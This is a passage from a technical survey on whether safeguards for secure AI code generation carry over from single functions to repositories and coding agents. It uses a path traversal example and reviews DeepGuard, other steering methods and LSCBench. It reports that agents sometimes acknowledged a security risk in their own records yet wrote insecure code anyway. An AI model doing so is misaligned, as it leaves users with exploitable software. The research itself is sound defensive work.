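# Extending code-security safeguards from single files to repositories and coding agents

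## Why security in one file differs from security in a repository

Research on secure code generation tries to make language models write programs that attackers cannot exploit. It has produced many safeguards, or methods for making generated code more secure: adding a sentence to the request, changing how the model picks its next word, training the model further, or checking the finished code. Researchers developed and tested most of these on one function or one file at a time. But programmers increasingly give the work to coding agents, which edit many files in a repository (a project's collection of files) over many steps. A safeguard that works on one function may or may not keep working in that setting. A safeguard's carry-over is the degree to which its effect persists beyond the request, file or turn where someone applied it.

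### Where a safeguard acts on a model

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. A decoding procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. Apart from what the model learned in training, this text is its only source of information, so a file that isn't in the text has no influence on the next token.

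A per-query safety cue is a security instruction or signal attached to one request, such as "avoid common vulnerabilities", that works by becoming part of the text the model reads. A token-level bias is a number added to a token's score during generation to make that token more or less likely. For example, it could favor the C function `snprintf`, which limits how much it writes into memory, over `sprintf`, which does not.

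*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared four methods for making generated code more secure. CodeGuard+ adds advice like "use snprintf" to the request and changes decoding to favour tokens that lead to secure code. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and insecure examples, while PromSec rewrites the request whenever a scanner finds a fault. The study tested these methods only on single functions, the usual setting for such work.

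Security cues help in that setting. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), adding an explicit security instruction to 119 short tasks increased the amount of code that was both working and secure, and hardly changed the amount of working code. But in *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of frontier models' code was still vulnerable even when the prompt included a request for secure code and the static-analysis guidelines.

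### How researchers judge generated code

Most of this research classifies flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's numbered catalogue of software weakness types. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, in which a program opens a file at a path supplied by a user without ensuring that the path stays inside the intended folder. Since `../` means "one folder up", a user who requests `../../etc/passwd` may receive a system file from outside that folder.

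The early reference point is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, on 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, and Copilot's top suggestion was unsafe in all three path-traversal scenarios. The 2021 version of Copilot is outdated, but two of the study's choices still matter. Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked, and they left out weaknesses that require reasoning beyond a single file. When a completion called a function that did not exist yet, they assumed the function was safe, which was a sensible way to avoid overcounting, but that assumption can be wrong in a repository.

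They relied mainly on static analysis, which searches source code for known weakness patterns without running it. Static analysis takes little effort and doesn't need a working program, but its rules match particular ways of writing code, and the same mistake can be written in many ways. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that one rule of the scanner CodeQL catches two insecure checks of a web address, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. The *CWEval* benchmark uses exploit tests, which run an attack against the built program to see whether it succeeds. For example, a test might check whether a hostile input hangs the program or whether an index reads past the end of an array. Each test gives direct evidence about the attack it runs, but no evidence about any other attack.

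Code that does nothing passes under either method, because it contains no weakness pattern and withstands every attack. Dai and colleagues found real cases, including a program that CodeGuard+ had reduced to its import lines and an empty function. Their results for PromSec with GPT-3.5-Turbo show that a security score can be badly misleading when it is measured separately from functionality. PromSec raised the share of programs that passed the scanner Bandit from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed both the functional tests and three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

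Hence the functional-and-secure rate, the share of attempts that pass both the functional tests and the security tests. Subtracting it from the share that pass the functional tests alone gives the proportion of attempts that work but are insecure:

*gap = functional rate − functional-and-secure rate*

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write code that is both working and secure. They tested 32 models on CWEval's 119 single-function tasks, with 100 attempts at each task and no security cue in the request. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini wrote working code in 94% of attempts, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were insecure. Every model family had a higher functional-and-secure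 rate at its newest version than at its first, but none closed the gap. Path traversal is still common. On the tasks that test for it, at least half of the working programs were insecure for every newest model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some weaknesses have only one or two tasks in the benchmark, so the figure for any single weakness is rough. Code generated from a single request has clearly improved since 2021, but it is still not safe. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether the context of a larger codebase would help.

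### What the agent loop adds

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list a folder, or a final message. The harness runs each tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final message. The whole process, from request to final message, is called a turn and can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

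An agent's loop can improve or weaken security. The agent can open another file to find a check missing from the current one, or run a test and fix what fails. But it also makes many more edits than a single request would, and any of them could break code that was sound.

A coding agent keeps state in several forms, including its conversation history. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool calls with every new turn, so a security instruction from the first turn is still in the prompt at the tenth. But the model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. The shorter version may keep the instruction intact, paraphrase it more weakly, or omit it.

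A new session starts without the old conversation, so only what is saved on disk carries over. Claude Code, for example, reads a project instruction file called CLAUDE.md, other rule files and an automatic memory, according to Anthropic's documentation. The code also carries over, including any mistakes earlier sessions left in it. A token-level bias leaves no instruction for later turns, only the code it helped to produce.

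### Path traversal across three files

A path traversal vulnerability can be contained in a single function. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked several older models for a web route that returns an image by name. Gemini's version opened any filename in the request. IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory`, a library function that only serves files from within a given folder. A reviewer can tell the safe version from the unsafe one by reading a dozen lines.

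Now spread the same job over three files. A route, the function that answers a particular web address, receives the file name:

```python
# routes.py
@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = check_name(request.args["name"])
    return open_upload(name).read()
```

A validator rejects any name that could leave the folder:

```python
# validator.py
def check_name(name):
    if "/" in name or "\\" in name or name in ("", ".", ".."):
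        abort(400)
    return name
```

A storage helper opens the file:

```python
# storage.py
ROOT = "/srv/uploads"

def open_upload(name):
    return open(os.path.join(ROOT, name), "rb")
```

The program is safe. `check_name` is its guard, meaning code in a repository that enforces a security rule. Some weeks later a user asks an agent for a preview feature, and the agent adds this to `routes.py`:

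```python
@app.get("/preview")
def preview():
    return open_upload(request.args["name"]).read(2000)
```

A request to the new `/preview` route for `../../etc/passwd` makes the helper open `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`, which is `/etc/passwd`, and the program sends the beginning of that file to whoever made the request. The helper has not changed, but it was safe only while its one caller validated the name first, and the new route calls it without doing so. The validator is still correct. The new route works, is short, reuses the project's helper, and contains no file operation that looks dangerous.

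To prevent this, a safeguard needs to connect several facts. The name comes from an outside user, which is visible in the new route. `open_upload` does no checking of its own, which is visible only in `storage.py`. `validator.py` already contains a suitable guard. Every caller has to run that guard before calling `open_upload`, but this rule isn't written in any file. An agent could infer it from the download route, or a programmer could write it down. Moving the check into `open_upload` would remove the need for the rule, but that edit lies outside the file the agent was working on.

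A cue such as "avoid common vulnerabilities" supplies none of these facts. At best, it makes the agent more likely to read `storage.py`. The safe version of the new line differs from the unsafe one by the tokens that spell `check_name`, a name that exists only in this project. A token-level bias derived from secure code in general might favour `send_from_directory`, but it would have to take the repository into account to favour `check_name`.

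Security checks can also miss the flaw in this example. A scanner has to follow data between files to trace the user's input to `open`, so one that examines a single function at a time finds nothing wrong. An exploit test for `/preview` would expose the flaw, but if the project's only exploit test attacks `/download`, it still passes after the edit.

Flaws of this kind are common. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) manually checked 300 functions that popular research datasets label vulnerable. They confirmed 151 as the source of a real vulnerability, and all 151 confirmations required information from outside the function, most often the behaviour of another function or the values a caller could pass in. The sample comes from datasets of known, patched flaws, and the researchers specialise in C and C++, so the proportion may differ for a small web application. For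 vulnerabilities that span functions, *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports an average of 2.8 layers of calls between the patched function and the one where the flaw takes effect.

### Flaws in applications that agents built

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly deployed web applications made by vibe coding, in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and an agent does nearly all the work of building it. The applications came from a set of 9,041 open-source projects made with Claude Code or the platform Lovable. AI auditors proposed possible flaws, and the study counted only those that two of the researchers confirmed. It found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 65.77%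 were rated Critical or High. The study had no matched group of human-written applications, so the 91% does not show that agents do worse than people.

The most common cause, at 55.5% of vulnerabilities, was a security requirement that the user never stated and the agent did not supply, such as escaping text before it goes into a web page. Another 9.3% came from what Deng and colleagues call incomplete change propagation, where one part of the code has a protection that another part lacks. The preview route is an example, because its new code bypasses an established guard. Older code can also lack a new protection, as in one application where an agent added a key check for a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers without it.

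They then replayed 70 of the vulnerable tasks with an agent, three times under each of eight configurations. The flaw came back in 25.7% of baseline runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%, and a reusable set of security instructions in the harness cut it to 11.9%. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally. For incomplete change propagation, each of the two successful measures reduced the count from 4 runs in 30 to 1 in 30, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. So a cue can have some effect inside an agent's loop. But in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record and the insecure code went in anyway.

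### Four parts of the question

Safeguards that work on single files can fail to carry over to repositories for different reasons, and an experiment that changes everything at once can't show which reason is responsible. It helps to split the question of whether they carry over into four.

- **Wider scope.** Does a safeguard that works on one function still work when the task covers a whole file or a feature across many files? There is more code to write, and the security-relevant line is a smaller part of it.
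- **Code elsewhere in the repository.** Can the safeguard make use of a guard like `check_name` in another file? The reverse matters as well, since an agent may copy a weakness that already exists nearby (vulnerability propagation).
- **Repeated turns.** Does secure code stay secure through later edits? A user might complain that `/download` rejects names with subfolders, and the quickest fix is to loosen the check.
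- **Lasting state.** Does anything persist into next month's session, when the conversation that explained the rule is gone and only the files remain?

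## DeepGuard: a token bias computed once from the prompt

DeepGuard computes a token-level bias once, from the prompt, and applies it at every step of generation. The bias favours tokens common in secure code over tokens common in vulnerable code. This may be enough for a twenty-line function, but it is less clear that it is enough for a feature spread over many files. DeepGuard's developers tested it only on short programs, so any conclusion about repositories has to be inferred from its formula and those tests.

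### Earlier ways to steer generation

DeepGuard belongs to a line of work that began with SVEN, introduced in *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023). SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a short sequence of vectors that takes the place of the internal state the model would have computed from earlier text. The prefix can influence every token the model generates. It was trained on 803 pairs of functions from real security fixes, each pair containing the code before and after the fix. The training objective was to change the model's behaviour on the tokens that the fix had altered and preserve it everywhere else. The prefix raised the share of secure programs generated by CodeGen-2.7B, a small code model, from 59.1% to 92.3%. Describing the code as secure in a comment above it had no such effect.

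In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) train a similar signal into the model's weights. Their method, SafeCoder, adds secure and insecure programs to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. It raises the probability of tokens that make a program secure, lowers the probability of those that make it insecure, and ignores the rest. Across 60 test scenarios, about 90% of the resulting programs were secure, roughly 30 percentage points more than without SafeCoder.

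Both figures measure security separately from functionality. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) retested SVEN on CodeGuard+, their new benchmark of 91 prompts. SVEN's code was both functional and secure 29.14% of the time, compared with 26.07% for the unmodified model.

Fu and colleagues' own method, constrained decoding, changes how the decoder picks tokens without changing the model. Later comparisons, including DeepGuard's, call this method CodeGuard+, which is also the benchmark's name. For each prompt, a person lists phrases that the program must contain, such as `snprintf` or a bounds check on an array index, and phrases that it must not contain. The decoder builds several programs at once. It inserts pieces of the required phrases into some of them, blocks tokens that could lead to a forbidden phrase, and keeps the most likely programs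 at each stage of progress. With these constraints, CodeGen-2.7B reached a functional-and-secure rate of 51.25%, compared with 33.77% under the same kind of decoding without them. However, someone has to know the right phrases before the model starts. Fu and colleagues also point out a difficulty for every method that works from left to right. An unfinished program that hasn't checked its input is neither safe nor unsafe, because it may still add the check a few lines later.

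CoSec, also from 2024, replaces the handwritten phrases with a second, smaller model trained on secure code. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, set out its rule. At each step the small model proposes a token. If *S* is the probability that the small model gives this token and *B* the probability that the main model gives it, the decoder accepts the proposal when

*0.3 < min(1, B / S)*

and otherwise lets the main model choose. The main model can thus veto a token that it considers far less likely than the small model does. But suppose *B* is 0.2. A proposal to which the small model gives a 90% probability fails the test, since 0.2 / 0.9 is 0.22, while one to which it gives only 10% passes. An unsure security model gets its way more easily than a confident one.

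Hu and colleagues expect the small model to be unsure mostly on unfamiliar code, which would include the names and conventions of a private repository. They modified the rule to ignore the small model whenever its confidence is low. On CWEval, with ten attempts per task, this raised the functional-and-secure score of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 44.2% to 56.8%. They limited completions to 256 new tokens, so the result covers only short programs. CoSec also has to run two models for every token, and *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) criticises this extra computation and the method's dependence on how well the small model generalises.

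### How DeepGuard computes its bias

*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the security signal from inside the main model instead. Each layer of a language model produces a vector, or hidden state, for every token, but only the last layer's hidden states feed directly into the token scores. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the classifier's confidence peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. It dropped from 0.9995 at layer 9 of 32 to 0.8574 at the last layer in Seed-Coder-8B, and from 0.89 to 0.33 in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Safeguards that learn only from the last layer may therefore miss some of the information about the code that earlier layers contain.

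DeepGuard combines the top four layers. For each token, it averages the four hidden states, compares each state with that average, and uses the results as weights in a new sum of the four states. This choice fits the diagnosis only loosely, because the peak lies below the top four layers in all four models with an early peak. Fusing still helped on Seed-Coder-8B, where the functional-and-secure rate was 80.71% with four fused layers and 73.76% with the last layer alone.

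A small neural network, the security analyzer, then takes the fused vector and a learned vector for the token as input. It gives each token a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more secure. A text's score is the mean of its token scores.

Huang and colleagues trained all this on SVEN's 803 pairs. They adapted the main model with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added to them. The training loss has three parts:

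*L = L_gen + 0.5 · L_sec + 1.0 · L_KL*

- *L_gen* is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token, applied to the secure programs, so that the model practises writing them.
- *L_sec* equals *max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul))*, where *s_sec* and *s_vul* are the analyzer's scores for the two versions of a program. It falls to zero once the secure version outscores the vulnerable one by the margin Δ.
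- *L_KL* penalises the adapted model for drifting away from the original model's token probabilities, which protects its general ability to write code.

During the same training, DeepGuard keeps a running score, or prior, for every token in the vocabulary. The prior goes up by a fixed step when the token appears in a secure program and down by the same step when it appears in a vulnerable one, and it stays between −1 and 1. A token that appears in both versions of a program gains and loses equally, which is presumably why most priors are near zero. The highest priors include `return`, `if` and `args` at 1.00, `NULL` at 0.99 and `subprocess` at 0.75. The lowest include `format` at −1.00, `os` at −0.45, `sql` at −0.42 and `.system` at −0.36. Much of this makes sense, because programs often let an attacker's text into a command or a database query by formatting strings. Other priors, such as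 −0.33 for `fake`, look like accidents of a small dataset.

When a request arrives, the model reads the prompt once, and the analyzer computes the prompt's mean score, *s̄*. The bias is then

*b = (1 − s̄) × T / max|T|*

where *T* is the list of priors and the division scales the largest of them to 1 or −1. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) At every step, DeepGuard adds this list to the model's token scores, or logits, *z*:

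*z′ = z + b*

The priors determine which tokens gain and which lose. The prompt changes only the size of these shifts, through the single number 1 − *s̄*.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens. The risky one has a logit of 2.0 and a normalised prior of −0.8, and the safe one has a logit of 1.5 and a normalised prior of +0.6. The probability of the risky token is *1 / (1 + e^(safe logit − risky logit))*.

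| | No bias | Prompt score 0.4 | Prompt score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, 1 − *s̄* | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Risky token's logit | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.48 = 1.52 | 2.0 − 0.08 = 1.92 |
| Safe token's logit | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.36 = 1.86 | 1.5 + 0.06 = 1.56 |
| Probability of the risky token | 62% | 42% | 59% |

The bias makes the safe token the more likely one when the analyzer rates the prompt as fairly dangerous, and changes almost nothing when it rates the prompt as harmless.

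In practice the effect can be more abrupt. Huang and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.1, which means the logits are divided by 0.1 before being turned into probabilities, so every difference between them grows tenfold. If the bias is applied before this division, as the formula suggests, the risky token's probability in the example falls from 99% to 3% at a prompt score of 0.4, but only to 97% at a score of 0.9. The more likely of the two tokens changes at a score of about 0.64, so a moderate error in the prompt's score could decide which one the model writes.

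### What a long prompt would do to the score

Most of a coding agent's prompt, such as files, command output and session history, has nothing to do with security. The following is an inference from the formula, and Huang and colleagues did not measure it.

A 200-token request with a mean score of 0.4 gives a multiplier of 0.6 on its own. Adding 19,800 tokens of ordinary repository code with a mean score of 0.9 raises the mean for the whole prompt to 0.895 and lowers the multiplier to about 0.1, which makes the risky token in the example the more likely one again. This happens because the request, though as dangerous as before, now supplies only 1% of the tokens in the average.

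How much the bias would shrink depends on how the analyzer scores harmless code. In the one SQL injection example that Huang and colleagues plotted, neutral tokens scored above 0.6 and the dangerous ones close to zero. If repository code averaged 0.6, the multiplier in a long prompt would settle near 0.4. The bias would then keep some of its strength, but it would be almost the same whether the task was a login page or a colour picker. Whatever the average, the prompt's score would depend mostly on the repository code and very little on the task.

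### Results on short programs

The main test has 18 scenarios covering the same nine weakness types as the training data. In each, the model completes a short program in Python or C, such as one that returns a requested image or deletes an email address from a database. Huang and colleagues generated 100 completions per scenario and checked them with unit tests and the scanner CodeQL. The table gives the functional-and-secure rates in percent, where "Instruction" means a plain request to write safe code.

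| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | SVEN | SafeCoder | CoSec | CodeGuard+ | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.59 | 62.29 | 70.47 | 52.65 | 63.06 | 71.18 | 80.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.88 | 70.24 | 61.12 | 67.41 | 64.12 | 70.29 | 73.35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.00 | 58.53 | 61.00 | 52.18 | 59.18 | 76.47 | 68.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.76 | 64.59 | 68.06 | 58.12 | 62.18 | 75.82 | 70.35 |
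| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.76 | 74.47 | 74.24 | 74.82 | 62.82 | 63.82 | 80.71 |

DeepGuard beats the unmodified model, SVEN, SafeCoder and CoSec on all five models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it reaches 80.76%, against 70.47% for SVEN. Huang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.9% over SVEN, or about 8 percentage points. Because there are so few scenarios, each is worth 5 to 6 points, and a handful can account for most of a lead. The models are also small by current standards.

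On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, SafeCoder cut the share of working programs from 91.00% to 63.94%, which more than cancelled its security gain. The plain instruction lowered the combined rate on two models, but on Seed-Coder-8B it achieved about two thirds of DeepGuard's improvement without any training.

Among programs that work, DeepGuard's are the most often secure on three of the five models in the paper's results table, although Huang and colleagues write that this holds for all five. CodeGuard+ leads DeepGuard by 92.86% to 84.91% on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and by 86.57% to 79.52% on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. SafeCoder is also ahead of DeepGuard on the larger model. CodeGuard+ has higher functional-and-secure rates on both models too, but it has the advantage of handwritten phrases that come close to giving the decoder the answer.

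The most informative result for carry-over comes from switching the bias off. On Seed-Coder-8B, the adapted weights score 61.47% without the bias, compared with 80.71% for the full method and 61.76% for the untouched model. The weight changes alone therefore bring no improvement for this model in this test, and the whole gain depends on the bias at generation time. If a long prompt weakens the bias, the adapted weights won't make up for the loss.

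Another variant keeps the priors but replaces the prompt-dependent multiplier with a constant 0.5. Its rate is 66.88%, which preserves about 5 of the 19 points that the bias had added. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the multiplier, even when the prompt is short, though this result doesn't show whether the constant was too small in general or wrong for particular prompts. The multiplier is also the part of the formula that a repository's worth of text would distort.

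DeepGuard generalises somewhat to weaknesses outside its training data. Huang and colleagues tested it on 12 scenarios covering four further types of weakness, including buffer overflows and unsafe loading of stored data. The share of working programs that were secure stayed high on all five models, while SVEN's dropped more sharply on some. These scenarios are as short as the others, so they test new weaknesses but not longer code.

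The bias also has a cost on harmless tasks. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems that test functionality and have little to do with security. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt, in percent:

| Model | Unmodified | DeepGuard | DeepGuard without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.8 | 24.5 | 29.4 |
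| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4 | 72.1 | 79.6 |

The bias lowers each model's general correctness by between 5 and 7.5 points, because harmless programs also format strings and import `os`, and the bias makes both less likely. Huang and colleagues suggest turning it off when general correctness matters more, which would return Seed-Coder-8B to its original level of security. That works when the user knows in advance which requests are sensitive. But an agent building a feature writes ordinary and security-relevant code in the same session, often in the same file, so it would have to switch the bias on and off as it went.

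### Refreshing the bias

Huang and colleagues recognise that a bias computed from the prompt can't react to a risk that appears later in the generated code, so they tried recomputing it every *k* tokens while the model wrote 300 tokens.

| Refresh interval | Time (seconds) | Tokens per second | Times computed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (default) | 6.886 | 43.57 | 1 | – |
| Every 64 tokens | 9.550 | 31.42 | 5 | 38.7% |
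| Every 16 tokens | 20.366 | 14.73 | 19 | 195.8% |
| Every 4 tokens | 63.723 | 4.71 | 75 | 825.4% |
| Every token | 239.097 | 1.25 | 300 | 3,372.2% |

DeepGuard calls refreshing the bias every 64 tokens a practical compromise. The experiment measured only time, so it doesn't show whether refreshing the bias made the code safer. Between refreshes, a model can write several lines of code, enough to read a user's input and open a file with it.

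An agent that writes 5,000 lines at roughly ten tokens a line generates about 50,000 tokens. At the speeds in the table, this would take about 19 minutes with no refreshes, 27 minutes with a refresh every 64 tokens, and 11 hours with a refresh at every token. These estimates assume that a refresh takes as long late in a session as it does within the first 300 tokens. If each refresh rereads all the text so far, the runs with refreshes would take longer.

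A more efficient implementation could probably avoid much of this. The model already computes hidden states for each new token, and those of earlier tokens don't change, so the analyzer could score only the new tokens and update a running mean. But averaging would still be a problem, because a few new tokens barely change the mean of a long text. Adding 64 tokens with a score of 0.1 to a text of 20,000 tokens with a mean of 0.9 lowers the mean by less than 0.003. To respond to what the agent has just written, DeepGuard would need to average over recent text only, which is not the method Huang and colleagues tested.

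An agent's loop would also recompute the bias automatically, because every tool call leads to a new prompt. A dangerous new file could then influence the next edit, but its share of the mean would shrink as the session's history grew.

### When safety depends on another file

DeepGuard works best when safe and unsafe code differ by only a few nearby tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a program lists the contents of a folder that the user names. The unmodified model builds the command `ls` plus the folder name as a formatted string and runs it through the system shell, so a user can add a second command. The model with DeepGuard passes `ls` and the folder name as separate items in a list. Both versions call `subprocess`, whose token has a high prior, so they are separated instead by the `f` that opens a formatted string in Python, which the bias makes less likely. The safe choice here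 is the same in nearly every program.

The preview route in the upload server is different, because the same call to `open_upload` is safe or unsafe depending on whether the helper in another file checks the name. DeepGuard's bias is almost the same in both cases. The position of the check might slightly change the prompt's mean score, but that changes only the multiplier, which is never negative. If the priors favour one token over another, they favour it in every repository, so a fixed preference among tokens can't determine whether this call needs a guard before it.

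The published priors for the tokens `args` and `request` are 1.00 and −0.33, yet the safe and unsafe versions of the route each need both tokens. The token `_name` has a prior of 0.78. If the model's vocabulary splits `check_name` into `check` and `_name`, the bias would make the guard more likely, but only by coincidence, and it would favor `file_name` and `user_name` just as much.

The training data contribute to the same effect. He and Vechev deliberately excluded fixes that only make sense in one project from their 803 pairs. Their example is a fix in the network tool tcpdump that adds a call to `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, a bounds check that exists nowhere else. Excluding such fixes was reasonable for everyday code completion, because a model should not learn to insert tcpdump's checks into other programs. But such calls are typical guards, and the dataset DeepGuard inherited lacks examples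 of using them.

The model can still find `check_name` on its own if the agent has opened the validator or the other routes, but the bias doesn't help it do so. Constrained decoding could force `check_name` into the program only if a person had already seen that it was needed and written it as a constraint.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their function-level tests in Python and C/C++ do not fully capture vulnerabilities that depend on several files or on interactions across long stretches of code. They also note that matched pairs of vulnerable and secure programs are expensive to produce. DeepGuard needs access to a model's hidden states, so outside developers can't add it to the closed models behind agents such as Codex and Claude Code, although the companies that run those models could.

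### Steering inside the model and training its weights

One alternative is to intervene before the model produces its token scores. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, do this with attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. To find the most influential heads, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the safe version of a program over the vulnerable one. Their method, DuoSteer, then adds a vector to the output of those heads at every step. The vector is the average difference between a head's output on safe code and its output on vulnerable code. Adding this vector often broke the program, so DuoSteer also adds a second vector, derived from working and non-working programs, to the heads that matter most for correctness.

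DuoSteer's added vectors are fixed, like DeepGuard's bias, but they are added in the middle of the computation, so their effect on a token can vary with the surrounding text. DuoSteer is therefore at least capable of favouring a call in one place and not in another. It is an open question whether it could learn to detect a guard in a different file.

DuoSteer's results vary widely by type of weakness. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of programs that load stored data unsafely fell from 64.7% to zero, while the share judged correct rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. For path traversal, the vulnerable share fell only from 32.9% to 30.0%, and correctness dropped from 72.9% to 61.4%, so the model was worse overall. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had a similar reduction in path traversal vulnerabilities, but its correctness improved. Yan and Yao chose the steering strength for each weakness on the same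 questions used for the evaluation, so these figures are closer to the best achievable result than to what a user should expect. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unmodified Llama model on four of the five weakness types.

The test covered only 274 Python questions, each asking the model to fill in an isolated function. Yan and Yao acknowledge that real code generation often involves repository files and edits over several turns, which their questions lack. DuoSteer also needs access to the model's internal activations, so it faces the same obstacle with closed models as DeepGuard.

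*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the signal into the weights with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Most earlier work of this kind gave one reward to a whole program, which gives little information about which line mattered. In the paper's framework, SRCode, a stronger "teacher" model reads each generated program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher also finds a vulnerability, it sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and SRCode spreads this penalty evenly over all the program's tokens.

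Before this stage, the model learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities from ordinary examples. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the complete procedure raised the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 38.5%, and on its Python tasks from 45.0% to 54.2%. Without the token-level rewards, the C and C++ rate was 30.8%, slightly below the 32.7% reached with the repair examples alone, so reinforcement learning helped only with token-level rewards. Unlike DeepGuard's bias, the training did not reduce performance on general coding tasks. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval in which solutions must reuse earlier code, the model improved from 65.9% to 69.5%.

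SRCode has an advantage for agents because its trained weights apply in every file, turn and session. It doesn't depend on a prompt score that a long context could dilute or that would need refreshing, and it adds no computation when the model generates code. Its weights can also make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another, instead of applying a fixed preference among tokens. But what the model learns depends on what the teacher rewards. Because the teacher judges the generated program, the model can learn habits such as checking a buffer's length, but the training doesn't specifically teach it that a helper two files away relies on its callers to validate a name.

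Quan and colleagues tested SRCode with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on three security benchmarks of short coding tasks, mainly in C and C++. SRCode's signal would be present throughout a repository, but they did not measure how much it improves security there.

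## LSCBench: the same vulnerability in a function, a file and a repository

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines how security changes as a coding task grows. Its benchmark, LSCBench, released in October 2026, turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks for a coding agent, which has to rewrite a function in the first, a file in the second and a large part of a repository in the third. The agent has to avoid the same vulnerability in each task while writing increasing amounts of code.

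The main experiment adds no safeguard and measures whether the secure coding habits a model learned in training persist at every scope. A second experiment adds a one-sentence security reminder to each task.

### Three tasks from one vulnerability

Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 115 are in the CVE list, the standard public register of flaws in released software. The other 35 come from Java applications prepared by experts. The full set covers seven languages and 24 CWE types. The CVE tasks build on *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI agents turn a brief public record into a runnable copy of the vulnerable program, with a fix and tests. When Luo and colleagues ran it on 215 vulnerabilities that experts had already reproduced by hand, 95% of its fixes passed the experts' tests.

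Wu and colleagues started from the fix for each vulnerability. The function task masks every function that the fix changed, because masking only the changed lines would have shown the agent where the fix belongs. The file task removes every file that the fix changed. The repository task removes a wider part of the source code, up to 8,000 lines and 50 files, and leaves the build system and dependencies in place. For 68 vulnerabilities, it removes all the source code. For nine, nothing beyond the fixed files fits under the limit, so the repository task removes no more than the file task.

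Even a function task takes place inside a real project, and 65 of the 150 vulnerabilities involve code in several files. The smallest LSCBench task is therefore larger than the single-function tests in most earlier work.

The agent receives a specification of what the missing code must do, with no mention of security. In one Java task, a 322-line specification gives the system command that a service must run to mount a disk, but leaves open how the program starts it. When the agent finishes, a separate container rebuilds the project and runs functional tests and exploit tests that the agent never saw.

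### Checks on the tests and specifications

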